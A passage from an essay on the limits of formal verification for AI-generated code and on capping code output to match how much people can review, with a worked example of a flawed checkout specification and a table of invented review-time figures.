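A specification that requires a checkout to charge between $0 and the full price stops the shop from paying people to shop or charging them more than the full price, but it doesn't ensure that discounts are applied correctly. If the checkout subtracts a $20 discount twice from a $100 order, it charges $60, which meets the specification. An AI could prove that the checkout meets the specification for every possible order, and the proof checker would be right to accept the proof, but the shop would still lose $20 on each such order. The specification should have required the amount charged to equal the full price minus the discount.

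Such gaps are harder to see in real specifications, which may run to hundreds of pages. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) mentions a related problem in mathematics, where about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI (13%) didn't state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper, though they may have contained correct proofs of other statements.

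In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck is now writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but they give a good example. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to have a model translate part of Anthropic's software into formal language, and got 16 pull requests that fixed real bugs. These pull requests add to the review queue, and, as Tolmach and Klaus point out, finding bugs this way doesn't show that the rest of the code is correct.

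Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about verification but doesn't feel confident in a system just because someone calls it "formally verified", since people use the term to mean many different things. Verification saves the most human attention when the specification is short and stable, as it is for a compression format. It saves much less for a shop that changes its discount rules every month, because someone has to rewrite and reread the specification each time.

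### Producing only what people can review

If people must read everything and can't read any faster, the remaining option is to give them less to read. A team could cap open pull requests, or require each programmer to review one change for every change they submit. Under Debian's resolution, which includes a similar limit, contributors who plan automated changes to many packages should first seek agreement from the project.

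Monperrus objects that making agents wait for human reviewers throws away the benefit of AI coding. How much it throws away depends on how people spend their time. Suppose a programmer has 30 hours a week for writing and reviewing, and each change takes 40 minutes to review. Before AI, a change took six hours to write, and with an agent it takes one:

| Arrangement | Changes submitted a week | Hours spent reviewing |
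|---|---|---|
| Before AI, one review per change | 4.5 | 3 |
| With agents, no review | 30 | 0 |
| With agents, one review per change | 18 | 12 |
| With agents, reviewing capped at 6 hours | 9 | 6 |

Reviewing everything reduces this team's output from a possible 30 changes to 18, which is still four times as much as before AI. But it takes 12 hours of reading, which is more than the six to ten that the median respondent to Newman and colleagues' survey reported and may be more than most people can do attentively. If the team stops at six hours, its output is only twice the old level. These figures are invented, and the example is generous because it assumes that AI-written changes take no longer to review. If they took 80 minutes each, the team could review only 4.5 changes in six hours, and the gain from AI would disappear.

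Some of the lost changes may have had little value. Chen and Stratton found that firms with coding agents opened 23% more pull requests without a clear increase in completed tasks. When much of the extra code is waiting in a queue or adding little, a cap reduces useful work by less than it reduces the number of changes. It also gives authors a reason to submit their best work first.

But authors can get around a cap on the number of changes by making each one bigger, so the team would also have to limit size. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. The cap also delays useful work, including repairs to security flaws that attackers may already know about. A team can let urgent repairs skip the queue, but people write those in a hurry, and a mistake can leave the flaw open while everyone believes it is fixed.
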